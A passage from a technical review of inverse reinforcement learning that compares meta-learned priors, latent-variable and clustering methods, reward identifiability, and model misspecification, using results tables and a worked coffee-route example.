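| Behaviour cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| IRL after ordinary pre-training | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
| MandRIL before any demonstration | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

The prior added eight to ten points on the carrying tasks and no more than three on the simpler ones, where five demonstrations were nearly enough without it. Ordinary pre-training, which fits a single reward to all the earlier tasks, gave worse results than a random start. Experience with other tasks helps only if training turns it into a prior that a few demonstrations can easily change.

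Behaviour cloning did far worse than IRL from scratch, although neither had a learned prior. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward inference, because the IRL methods could also plan in a model of each house and, according to the paper, received more than 2,000 images of it on average. It does show that, with this extra information, IRL can infer a useful reward from five demonstrations.

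### A latent variable inside IRL

MandRIL stores what it has learned in the starting parameters of the network. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* instead adds a latent variable to IRL, a short list of numbers describing the task. Its method, PEMIRL, uses an encoder to infer these numbers from one demonstration and a reward network that takes them as an extra input. An adversarial version of maximum entropy IRL trains the reward network together with a policy that uses the same numbers. The training demonstrations are not labeled by task.

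The reward network could learn to ignore the latent variable, as decoders do in posterior collapse. PEMIRL therefore includes a training term that favours rewards that lead to behaviour from which the latent variable can be inferred. In one maze experiment, removing the term lowered the average return from −14 to −39.

The experiments used four simulated domains: steering a point through a maze, making a four-legged "ant" walk forwards or backwards, sweeping an object to a target, and pushing a mug to a target. The ant had only those two tasks. Each of the other domains had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, and each method was given one demonstration of a test task.

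Two of the baselines also inferred a latent variable from the demonstration but decoded it into actions. Latent imitation used supervised learning, and latent InfoGAIL added a classifier that compared the policy's behaviour with the expert's. A third baseline, adversarial IRL without a latent variable, learned a single reward from all the demonstrations. The table shows each method's average return on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert scores 100%.

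| Method | Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for all tasks | 72 | 18 | 51 | 66 |
| Latent imitation | 97 | 27 | 82 | 94 |
| Latent InfoGAIL | 95 | 91 | 83 | 95 |
| PEMIRL | 95 | 88 | 89 | 95 |

Among methods with a latent variable, inferring a reward barely reduced performance. PEMIRL was within three points of the best method on every task and ahead of both action decoders on the sweeping task. The first row shows the effect of ignoring differences between tasks. It doesn't show how many demonstrations IRL would need to learn each test task from scratch, because that baseline never trained separately on a new task.

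The researchers then moved the maze's barrier after the demonstration, so the demonstrated route no longer worked. All the policies, including PEMIRL's own, headed for the wrong side and scored around −29. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's inferred reward scored −9.0, against −5.4 for an expert. One demonstration was enough to infer the goal, but the agent needed 5.4 million simulated steps of practice to learn how to reach it, compared with 4 million when it had the true reward.

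### A prior from practice

IRL can also get a prior without other people's demonstrations. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) first trains an agent on several tasks with known rewards in a simulator. Its method, BASIS, writes the reward as φ(s, x)·w, where a network learns the features φ and each task has its own weights w. A second set of outputs, the *successor features* ψ, predicts the discounted future total of each feature. These are much like Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, but for a given state and action. The value of an action is then ψ·w.

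For a new demonstrator, BASIS keeps the learned features and starts from the average of the practice tasks' weights. If the practice tasks were relevant, it then mainly has to learn the new w, which is a few numbers rather than a whole reward network, as in the k/(2n) calculation. BASIS also adjusts ψ in case the new task requires different behaviour.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS on a grid where the agent collects coloured fruit and on two driving simulators, a highway and a roundabout. In the fruit task, each practice reward favoured one colour, while the new demonstrator wanted 80 per cent red fruit and 20 per cent orange. The researchers compared BASIS with three baselines: IQ-Learn, an imitation method that can also produce a reward; inverse Q-learning, which infers a reward from scratch; and a method that used BASIS's network but pre-trained it on demonstrations instead of practice.

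BASIS surpassed the best performance of all three baselines with less than a third of the demonstrations. In the fruit task, its error in predicting the true reward was lower after 100 demonstrations than the baselines' error after 1,000. But it was still some way from the expert. With 10,000 demonstrations, the agent's return was 15 below the expert's, which was 40. (The pseudocode treats each recorded step as a demonstration, so 10,000 may represent far fewer complete runs.)

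Pre-training explains only part of the reduction to a third. A version of BASIS without it matched or outperformed all three baselines in the fruit and highway tasks, so part of the advantage there came from the design of the network and its training objective. That version did poorly on the roundabout, where the prior evidently mattered more. Pre-training also requires someone to choose practice tasks that resemble what demonstrators will want, a limitation Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge. A driver who cares about something absent from every practice task poses the same problem as the coffee carrier who belongs to neither type.

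### Clustering people, then inferring rewards

The experiments so far concern tasks or artificial agents, but Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) studied people in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*. Eighteen participants each gave three demonstrations of a job in which a person places screws and a robot drills them, switching roles with the robot to show how it should behave. An algorithm grouped the action sequences by which action tended to follow which, and chose the number of groups with a criterion that penalises extra ones. It found two groups, "safe" participants who wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, and "efficient" participants who wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was placed. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm then inferred one reward for each group.

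To test the grouping, Nikolaidis and colleagues left out each participant in turn, learned the types from the other 17, and used the left-out person's three demonstrations to assign them a type. The assignments agreed with an expert's labels 96.5 per cent of the time. The method identifies the type from patterns of actions and uses the reward only afterwards, to decide what the robot should do, so inferring a reward did not increase the number of demonstrations needed from the newcomer.

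They also compared the robot's policy with one from an earlier method that learned from the new person alone, using the same three demonstrations. When a simulated partner repeated the person's demonstrated moves, the two policies earned about the same reward, because three demonstrations already covered what the partner would do. As the partner made more random moves, the policy learned from the new person alone fell behind, because its three demonstrations didn't cover the situations that resulted. The robot's policy was unaffected, since the reward for each type was learned from many people's demonstrations.

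In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, a 2015 follow-up, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues asked people to refinish the surface of a box while a robot held it. Demonstrations from 15 people yielded four types, which differed in where the box went and whether the robot tilted and lowered it. Another 36 people then worked with the robot without giving demonstrations in advance. The robot inferred each person's type from their hand movements as they worked. The analysis included 30 of the 36.

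Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned rewards than when they had to direct it by voice (*p* < 0.01). They also found it more responsive than a robot using rewards written by an expert (*p* = 0.01). Average completion times were 103 seconds with the learned rewards, 107 with voice commands and 111 with the expert's rewards, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The study didn't test IRL that learned each person separately, so it didn't measure how many demonstrations the types saved. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest starting from a newcomer's type and then refining the model for that person, which would also help someone who fits none of the four types.

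Grouping by actions can separate people who want the same thing but go about it differently. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, group trajectories by reward instead. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. Given the current rewards, it computes the probability that trajectory i came from reward k,

ζᵢₖ ∝ νₖ · Π πₖ(x | s),

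where νₖ is how common reward k is, πₖ is the policy that reward k implies, and the product runs over the trajectory's actions. It then refits each reward, weighting every trajectory by its probability. The first step is the two-type coffee calculation, with each type's habits now derived from a reward.

They tested this on a simulated animal that was hungry on 70 per cent of trajectories and thirsty on the rest. A single reward blended the two motives and described neither well, while the two-reward version recovered both. The method also predicted the movements of real mice in a maze better than the previous best method, which let the animal's reward change smoothly over time. But the user has to specify the number of rewards in advance. Zhu and colleagues list ten earlier methods that infer several rewards, the oldest from 2011, so IRL has long had alternatives to starting everyone from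 scratch.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Liu and Zhang (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence, in *Generalize and Guide*, that reward inference has a drawback of its own. They gave each method a few demonstrations of a new task and many of related tasks, then measured success on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks in which the positions of objects, tables or the robot varied.

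| Method | What it learns from the demonstrations | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhang's method | A reward in two parts | 81.2% |
| Demonstration-conditioned cloning | A policy | 40.7% |
| Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning | A classifier, used as a reward | 35.9% |
| Adversarial IRL on all tasks | A reward | 26.1% |
| PEMIRL | A reward with a latent variable | 11.0% |

Liu and Zhang infer from cloning's lead over the other baselines that a reliable reward is harder to learn than a policy when there are few demonstrations and large variations. But the ranking differs between tasks. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning succeeded in 53 per cent of maze runs and 26 per cent of block-stacking runs, against 15 and 0.4 per cent for cloning, though its results varied widely between training runs. The best method overall also infers a reward. One part of the reward is a classifier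 that learns from all the tasks to recognise expert behaviour in the new one, and the other encourages the robot to return to states like those in the demonstrations when it has strayed. The method did worse without the related tasks.

PEMIRL, which had performed about as well as the action decoders in 2019, came last. Liu and Zhang attribute this to the fixed training budget, which didn't allow the large amount of practice PEMIRL needs across the training tasks. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, three simpler methods, including ordinary cloning, averaged 70 per cent on five tasks, while Liu and Zhang's method averaged 85 per cent.

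Most research on personalising language models and robots still learns a reward function but shares parts of it between people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* aims to predict the choices of anyone in the population, not just new choices by people already in the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), everyone shares a set of basic reward functions, and an encoder infers a new user's weights on them from a few examples, without further training. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* goes further and fits one reward to each cluster of users, on the grounds that a single user's few, noisy labels make an individual reward very unstable. These methods learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations, but they address the same shortage of data about each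 person.

### How much of the gap comes from the prior

A clean test would vary both whether to learn from other people and whether to infer a reward, and plot learning curves for all four combinations on the same people. Existing experiments cover parts of this design. MandRIL's experiments infer a reward with and without the prior. IRL from scratch needed 20 or more demonstrations to match what IRL with the prior achieved with fewer than ten. PEMIRL's experiments use a latent variable throughout and compare decoding it into a reward with decoding it into actions. The reward decoder did about as well as the action decoders with no more demonstrations.

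Together, these results suggest that IRL does worse with a new person mostly because it lacks a prior, and in the coffee kitchen entirely for that reason. Liu and Zhang's baselines are the main evidence that inferring a reward adds a further disadvantage. With flexible networks and few demonstrations, the better of the two standard adversarial methods had a success rate about five percentage points below cloning's, though a better-designed reward more than reversed that gap. These results come from simulated tasks scored by success or return, so the proportions may differ for forecasts of what real people will do.

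## Ambiguous rewards and uninformative demonstrations

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) calls IRL "notoriously ill-posed" because infinitely many rewards can explain a person's demonstrations, however many there are. For forecasting what the person will do in a familiar place, this ambiguity is mostly not a reason for IRL to need more demonstrations than a method that only forecasts actions, because IRL mostly doesn't have to choose between these rewards.

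### Many rewards for one policy

The trips to the desk determine only *b* − 2*a*, the difference in reward between the two routes. Raising *a* by 1 and *b* by 2 lowers the reward of both routes by 6. The tiled route loses 6 for its 6 metres, and the carpeted route loses 4 for its 4 metres and 2 for the carpet. So the weights (*a*, *b*) = (0, 2.2), (1, 4.2) and (2, 6.2) all give the tiled route a probability of 0.9. For the same reason, the maximum entropy steps could end at a reward that describes someone who enjoys longer walks.

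Some changes to a reward leave behaviour the same in every building. The simplest is adding a constant, such as 10, to the reward of every trip, which changes nothing whether people are perfect optimisers or Boltzmann-rational. The constant has to apply to whole trips. An extra 1 for every metre walked would favour the tiles by 2, because that route is 2 metres longer, and would raise their probability from 0.9 to 0.985. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that constant shifts are harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. A reward that is the same for every trip fits any behaviour if people are perfect optimisers, as a reward of zero did in Ng and Russell's method. Boltzmann rationality rules out such a reward here, because someone with equal rewards for both routes would take the tiles only half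 the time.

Doubling every reward doesn't change what a perfectly optimal demonstrator does, but it raises the probability that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses the tiles from 0.9 to 0.99, unless β is also halved.

*Potential shaping* is harder to spot. It gives every state a number Φ, pays the person Φ on arrival and charges the same amount on departure. With discounting, the new reward is

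r′(s, x) = r(s, x) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Suppose the tiled corridor has Φ = 5 and everywhere else has 0. Entering the corridor earns an extra 5 and leaving it costs 5, so without discounting every trip has the same total reward as before. Someone who looked only at the reward for the first step into the corridor would conclude that the person likes the corridor.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the full set of possibilities for the maximum causal entropy model. With β at 1, every reward that leads to the policy π in a given environment has the form

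r(s, x) = ln π(x | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where V can be any function of the state. Perfect knowledge of the policy says nothing about V. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk values, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n values remain free. The coffee walk has one decision and two routes, which leaves one free value.

The ambiguity can be smaller than this if the reward depends only on the state. It may then shrink to a single constant, although *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that this holds only for some transition dynamics. The ambiguity can also be larger, because demonstrations don't determine the rewards of transitions that cannot happen (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). For example, if the office lift is always locked, the person's trips cannot reveal how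 much they would like to ride in it, however many trips we observe.

### Forecasts in the same office

Setting V to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives r(s, x) = ln π(x | s). For the coffee carrier, the reward is then ln 0.9, or −0.11, for the tiles and ln 0.1, or −2.30, for the carpet. The difference is 2.2, as it should be. This reward has no terms for metres or carpet, and anyone with a behaviour clone can write it down immediately.

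Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum causal entropy IRL, with the log-probabilities of a class of policies as its candidate rewards, is equivalent to behaviour cloning, which fits the same class of policies by maximum likelihood. The equivalence holds on any finite set of demonstrations. An IRL method with rewards as flexible as the clone's policies therefore needs exactly as many demonstrations as the clone to forecast equally well.

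Their second result covers rewards that are weighted sums of features. The excess log-loss per trajectory, compared with the best reward of this form, falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL gave a rate of only 1/√n, which meant that cutting the excess loss tenfold took 100 times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many. Behaviour cloning already had a 1/n guarantee, so the older theory made IRL seem to need more demonstrations than it does. The new guarantee requires bounded features and known dynamics, but it doesn't require the person to follow the model or the demonstrations to cover every state.

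Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the error in the reward weights. They count an error only to the extent that it changes behaviour, so in the original office, raising *a* by 1 and *b* by 2 would count as no error. Likewise, k is 1 in the k/(2n) approximation from the last section, because only one combination of the coffee reward's two weights affects the choice. Within one office, ambiguity if anything reduces the data needed, because weights that always act together take no more data to fit than one weight.

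The exception is when the analyst assumes perfect optimality. The rewards that fit then don't all make the same forecasts, because a reward of zero fits any behavior and predicts nothing. This ambiguity can ruin forecasts even in the original kitchen. More trips don't remove the problem, but it goes away if the analyst uses a choice model that assigns a probability to every action.

### A lower bound that grows with the number of states

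A theorem by Lazzati and colleagues seems to support the common view. In the worst case, a method that recovers the *feasible set*, which contains every reward under which the person's behavior is optimal, must observe the person in every state of the environment. This holds even if the dynamics and reward are linear in a few known features, the person never makes a mistake, and the learner can ask what the person would do in any state.

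To illustrate the proof, suppose there are 1,000 kitchens, each with a tiled and a carpeted route, and the reward depends only on a single weight, between −1 and 1, for taking the tiles. Anna takes the tiles in every kitchen, so any weight from 0 to 1 makes her choices optimal. Ben takes the tiles in 999 kitchens and the carpet in one. Only a weight of 0 makes his choices optimal, because any other weight makes at least one of them a mistake. A learner that has seen only tiles chosen, but hasn't checked every kitchen, cannot rule out that it is watching Ben, so it cannot be sure which set of rewards is correct.

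However, a forecaster who has seen ten of these kitchens, with tiles every time, can predict tiles everywhere. That forecast is right in all 1,000 kitchens for Anna and in 999 for Ben. The theorem is about how much data it takes to recover every reward that makes the person exactly optimal. One unusual choice can completely change that set of rewards while barely changing behaviour, so the theorem isn't evidence that IRL needs more demonstrations to predict what people do.

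Lazzati and colleagues draw a similar lesson and propose a less strict criterion. They measure how badly a reward fits by how much of it the person misses by not behaving optimally. In their example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the cake 1 and the other two 0. Neither belongs to the feasible set, because under both the person should have chosen the cake. But the person misses only 0.01 under the first, compared with 1 under the second. By the same measure, a weight of 1 on tiles fits Ben almost perfectly, with an average shortfall of 0.001 per kitchen.

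With this target, the sufficient number of demonstrations grows with the number of features and no longer depends on the number of states. If the analyst only wants to check a fixed list of candidate rewards, this number grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The method also needs data on how the environment works, which it can collect by exploring without the person.

IRL can approximate even the full feasible set in environments with a modest number of states. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) prove in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that a number of recorded episodes polynomial in the size of the environment is enough, provided the recordings cover the relevant states. They conclude that IRL is in a sense not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.

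### Forecasts in a new office

The coffee carrier moves to an office where the carpeted route is still 4 metres long but the tiled route is 10. The tiled route is now 6 metres longer than the carpeted one instead of 2, so the difference in reward between them (tiled minus carpeted) is *b* − 6*a*. The two rewards that gave the same forecasts for every trip in the old office now give different ones. With (*a*, *b*) = (0, 2.2), the difference is 2.2 and the forecast for the tiles remains 0.9. With (1, 4.2), the difference is −1.8 and the forecast drops to 0.14.

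If the person's true weights are (1, 4.2), an analyst who happened to choose (0, 2.2) has an expected log-loss of 1.99 per trip in the new office, compared with 0.69 for always forecasting 50%. More trips in the old office don't help. After 10,000 of them, the standard error of *b* − 2*a* is about 0.03, but the new forecast depends on (*b* − 2*a*) − 4*a*, and the old trips contain no information about *a* on its own.

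Potential shaping causes a similar problem. Suppose the learned reward includes the extra 5 for going through the corridor door and the penalty of 5 for walking from the corridor to the desk. In a new building where that door opens straight onto the desk, the person would get the extra 5 without the penalty. A prediction that assumes Boltzmann rationality would then overstate the odds of using the door by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

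Cao and colleagues connect this problem with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Forecasting those effects requires knowing the rewards people actually respond to, not just any reward that fits their past behaviour.

Methods without a reward have the same problem. A behaviour clone trained in the old office also predicts 0.9 in the new one. A latent-variable model makes the same prediction once it has identified the newcomer as careful, if its action decoder was trained only on choices between a 4-metre and a 6-metre route. The decoder can do better only if its training data include people in offices of different shapes, and those data would help IRL just as much.

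### Demonstrations from a second environment

A few trips in the new office resolve the ambiguity. If the person takes the tiles there 14 per cent of the time, *b* − 6*a* is about −1.8. Subtracting this from *b* − 2*a* = 2.2 gives 4*a* = 4, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 4.2.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing someone act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines that reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when a second environment doesn't help. If shaping the original reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward, both rewards fit everything the person does in either environment. In the coffee example, a second office doesn't help if its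 tiles also add exactly 2 metres.

These results assume that the analyst knows the person's policy in each environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies an experimenter who designs the environments, as a biologist might rearrange a maze. If the experimenter can choose them freely, a few environments are enough to remove all the ambiguity caused by observing uninformative behaviour.

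In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask how to choose from a fixed set of environments when demonstrations are scarce. Their learner first collects demonstrations in each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. They bound the reward lost in any new environment by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second never shrinks, and depends on parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones. For an analyst confined to the original office, the unknown value of *a* contributes to the second term.

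Their simulations used sets of ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and five actions. When the ten were equivalent, so that each revealed the same things about the reward, all the methods, including imitation and IRL, performed similarly, as the same-office argument predicts. The sets in the table were more varied. In the "evenly varied" sets, rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two environments, while in the "unevenly varied" sets some pairs were much more alike than others. The figures are the largest reward lost in any of 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

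| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen for information | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Imitation trained to cope with varied environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, IRL transferred slightly worse than behaviour cloning. A reward inferred from one environment may not generalise to new ones, even though generalisation is supposed to be IRL's strength. In the evenly varied sets, seeing several environments made a large difference to both IRL and imitation, larger than the gap between the two methods. These figures measure lost reward, not forecasting accuracy. The simulated experts also followed the choice model exactly, and the learner knew their value of β.

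A second experiment used 100 mazes with 49 cells and three possible goals. When the learner chose mazes for the information they would provide, without the initial round of taking each in turn, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when taking the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable cell was better than any other.

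### What makes a demonstration informative

For a choice between two routes, the value of a demonstration has a simple formula. Suppose many trips in the original office have already determined *b* − 2*a*, and the analyst wants to learn *a* from an office where the tiles add m metres. The *Fisher information* that each new trip provides about *a* is

p(1 − p)(m − 2)²,

where p is the probability that the person takes the tiles. The variance of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total information, so twice the information per trip means half as many trips. The table uses the true weights *a* = 1 and *b* = 4.2.

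| Extra metres over the tiles | P(tiles) | Information about *a* per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

An office where the tiles add 2.5 metres is so similar to the original that it needs about 60 times as many trips as one where they add 6 metres. At the other end of the table, the person would avoid a 20-metre detour under almost any plausible weights, so watching them do so reveals very little. The most informative trips put the person in a new situation where the decision is still fairly close.

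An unpredictable choice isn't necessarily informative. Someone choosing between two identical tiled corridors picks at random whatever their weights are. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from *active IRL*, in which the learner chooses where each demonstration starts. One earlier method chose the starting points from which the person's actions looked hardest to predict. The paper tested it on a grid with a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. Every action in jail has the same result, so the person acts at random there, and the method kept asking for demonstrations from jail and learned nothing.

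The random wandering in the sealed mazes was informative because the expert would have headed for any reachable cell that was more rewarding than the others. The person in jail acts at random under every possible reward, so their behavior gives no information about which reward they have.

Bajgar and colleagues instead choose the starting point with the greatest *expected information gain*, which is how much the next demonstration should reduce the learner's uncertainty on average. Their learner uses Bayesian IRL. They tried two versions, one to reduce uncertainty about the reward and one to reduce uncertainty about which of the learner's own actions are mistakes. Both learned an optimal policy for the jail grid within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

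For the second version, they also prove a guarantee. The learner wants a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, loses no more than ε compared with the best one. As long as no policy qualifies, some state exists where one more demonstration provides at least a certain amount of information. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, the search must end, and the expected number of demonstrations is at most

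4h·A²(A − 1)³·S / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and h is the initial uncertainty. The proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that the learner knows β and the dynamics, and that the states and actions are finite in number. Since h can itself grow with S, the bound can grow with the square of the number of states.

The bound is far too loose to predict how much data IRL needs. For a grid of 100 cells with β = 4 and both ε and δ at 0.1, it exceeds 30 million demonstrations, even if each cell offers only two actions. In the paper's experiment on such a grid, with two possible starting cells, a version of IRL that gave more weight to the cells the policy would visit met the target within 50 demonstrations of one action each.

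A robot can stop asking about the tiles once it knows they are better, but a forecaster also has to know whether the person takes them 70 or 95 per cent of the time. Neither version therefore has quite the right objective for forecasting.

People can also choose informative demonstrations themselves. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the robot decides when it has seen enough demonstrations. It samples many rewards from its posterior and calculates how much its current policy would lose under each. It scales the loss so that the best policy loses nothing and a random one loses 100 per cent. In the user study, which had 11 participants, the robot stopped asking for demonstrations once it was 95 per cent confident that the loss was below 30 per cent. On average, participants had to demonstrate an action in 22 per cent of the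 states in a grid world and 25 per cent in a driving task. Abbeel and Ng's worst-case bound would require about 180,000 demonstrations for the same level of loss on a comparable set of grid worlds.

As described earlier, participants' demonstrations reduced the number needed by over 60 per cent compared with random ones in simulation. When the robot picked the states itself, also in simulation, the saving was only about 13 per cent. If the participants' demonstrations were more informative, as the paper suggests, one likely reason is that the participants knew what they wanted the robot to learn, while the robot had to estimate where its gaps were. But the participants were deliberately teaching, unlike taxi drivers or people carrying coffee, whose records may consist mostly of the same easy choice repeated. An estimate of IRL's data needs based on a teaching experiment could therefore be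 much too low for recorded behaviour.

### Forecasting when the reward remains ambiguous

Often, the analyst has only the trips from the old office but must still forecast for the new one. Lazzati and Metelli divide the existing approaches into three groups. The first picks any reward that fits the demonstrations, which may be the wrong one. The second uses the worst reward that fits, which can make it too cautious. The third averages over the rewards that fit, and this is the approach they favour.

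For the coffee carrier, suppose the analyst knows that *b* − 2*a* is 2.2 and that *a* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging the forecasts for the new office over these values of *a* gives a probability of 0.54 for the tiles. The table shows the expected log-loss per trip for this forecast and the two extreme ones.

| Forecast for the tiles | If *a* is really 0 | If *a* is really 1 |
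|---|---|---|
| 0.90, from *a* = 0 | 0.33 | 1.99 |
| 0.14, from *a* = 1 | 1.77 | 0.41 |
| 0.54, the average | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The average is never very good, but it avoids the large losses that come from picking the wrong reward.

This calculation relies on knowing that only metres and carpets matter and roughly how large *a* can be. Lazzati and Metelli consider an analyst who knows nothing of the kind. Even then, the average depends on the prior. They show that treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours some policies over others before the person has done anything. They therefore construct priors that give every policy the same weight, and derive a formula for the *centroid*, or average, of the rewards that fit. Under maximum causal entropy, and after harmless rescaling, it is

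r(s, x) = ln π(x | s).

Anyone can read this reward off a behaviour clone. In the new office, it still gives the tiles a probability of 0.9, because it assigns a value to the action regardless of the extra metres. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli had an expert on a grid repeatedly choose the "right" arrow. They then reversed the arrows, so that "right" moved the agent left, and the policy based on the centroid kept choosing "right". This would have been a mistake if the expert had wanted to reach the right-hand side, but the demonstrations didn't show whether the expert cared about the location or the arrow.

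The centroid takes little data to estimate. For a person who always does the same thing in the same state, the number of trips required is ln(S/δ)/p, where S is now the number of states the person visits, p is the chance that a trip passes through the rarest of them, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. If the person visits 20 states and passes through the rarest on one trip in 20, about 120 trips are enough to determine the centroid exactly with 95 per cent confidence. People who vary their actions require more trips.

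Without knowledge of features or a second environment, then, averaging over rewards leads back to copying behaviour. With them, a little new evidence can change the forecast substantially. If the analyst who started from 0.54 sees the person cross the carpet once in the new office, the forecast for the next trip falls to 0.41, whereas another thousand trips in the old office would have left it at 0.54.

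## When people do not choose as the model assumes

The trips in the old office leave *a* undetermined even if the person follows the Boltzmann formula exactly. Real people don't, which causes a different problem. A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the way the data arose. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, gives the example of fitting a straight line to points on a curve. Plenty of data will determine the slope precisely, but the slope depends on which part of the curve the points came from, and the line predicts badly elsewhere. More data fixes overfitting, where a model with too little data fits the noise, but it doesn't fix misspecification.

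### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a coffee carrier tosses a coin each morning to choose between tiles and carpet, and keeps to that route for all five of the day's trips. Over a year, half the trips are over the tiles. A Boltzmann model that treats trips as independent fits *b* − 2*a* = 0 and gives each route a probability of 0.5 on every trip. It predicts only half the trips correctly, whether it has data from ten trips or ten thousand. A model with one hidden variable per day also starts each morning at 0.5, but the first trip shows which route was chosen, so the model predicts the other four correctly. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, and its average log-loss is 0.14 per trip, compared with 0.69 for the model that treats trips as independent.

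The expected loss of a fitted model is the sum of three terms. The first is the person's unpredictability, which is 0.14 per trip here. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the closest behaviour the model can represent, which is 0.55 here. The third is estimation error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and is the only term that more demonstrations reduce. The first two terms sum to 0.69, so no number of demonstrations can bring the expected loss of the model of independent trips down to a target of 0.5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee for IRL covers only the estimation error.

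When data are scarce, a wrong model can predict better than a correct one. Suppose a model with one parameter has an excess loss of 0.05 that more data cannot remove, and a model with ten parameters has no such loss (these figures are invented). By the k/(2n) approximation, their total excess losses after n choices are about 0.05 + 1/(2n) and 10/(2n). The wrong model predicts better until the analyst has seen about 90 choices.

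A behaviour clone that sees only the kitchen has the same limit on its accuracy for the coin-tosser as IRL does, so the limit doesn't come from inferring a reward. IRL can do better if the analyst includes the day's earlier route in the state and lets the reward depend on repeating it. But a hidden variable in the wrong place makes forecasts worse. The two-type model assumes that each person is careful or hurried for life, so after a first day of five tiled trips, its forecast for the next morning is worse than an even guess, as it was for the newcomer who fitted neither type.

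### A latent variable over whole policies

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) model people who are consistent in ways that a reward doesn't explain. Their example is a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the analyst has already fixed the reward, Boltzmann rationality still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent of the earlier ones.

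Their alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to policies instead of trajectories:

P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. In effect, the person draws a policy once and then follows it. Policies that earn more are more probable, and each observed action shifts probability towards the policies that would have produced it.

The formula also needs a starting distribution, which weights the policies before the reward is taken into account. Laidlaw and Dragan use one with a parameter α, where small values favour policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same state. If the two coffee routes are equally rewarding, the forecast for the tiles after t tiled trips out of n is (t + α)/(n + 2α). Setting α = 1 gives the quick counter. With α = 0.2, the value used in most of the experiments, one tiled trip raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.86 and a second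 raises it to 0.92. If the analyst restarts this model every morning, its average loss on the coin-tosser is 0.21 per trip, not far from the minimum of 0.14.

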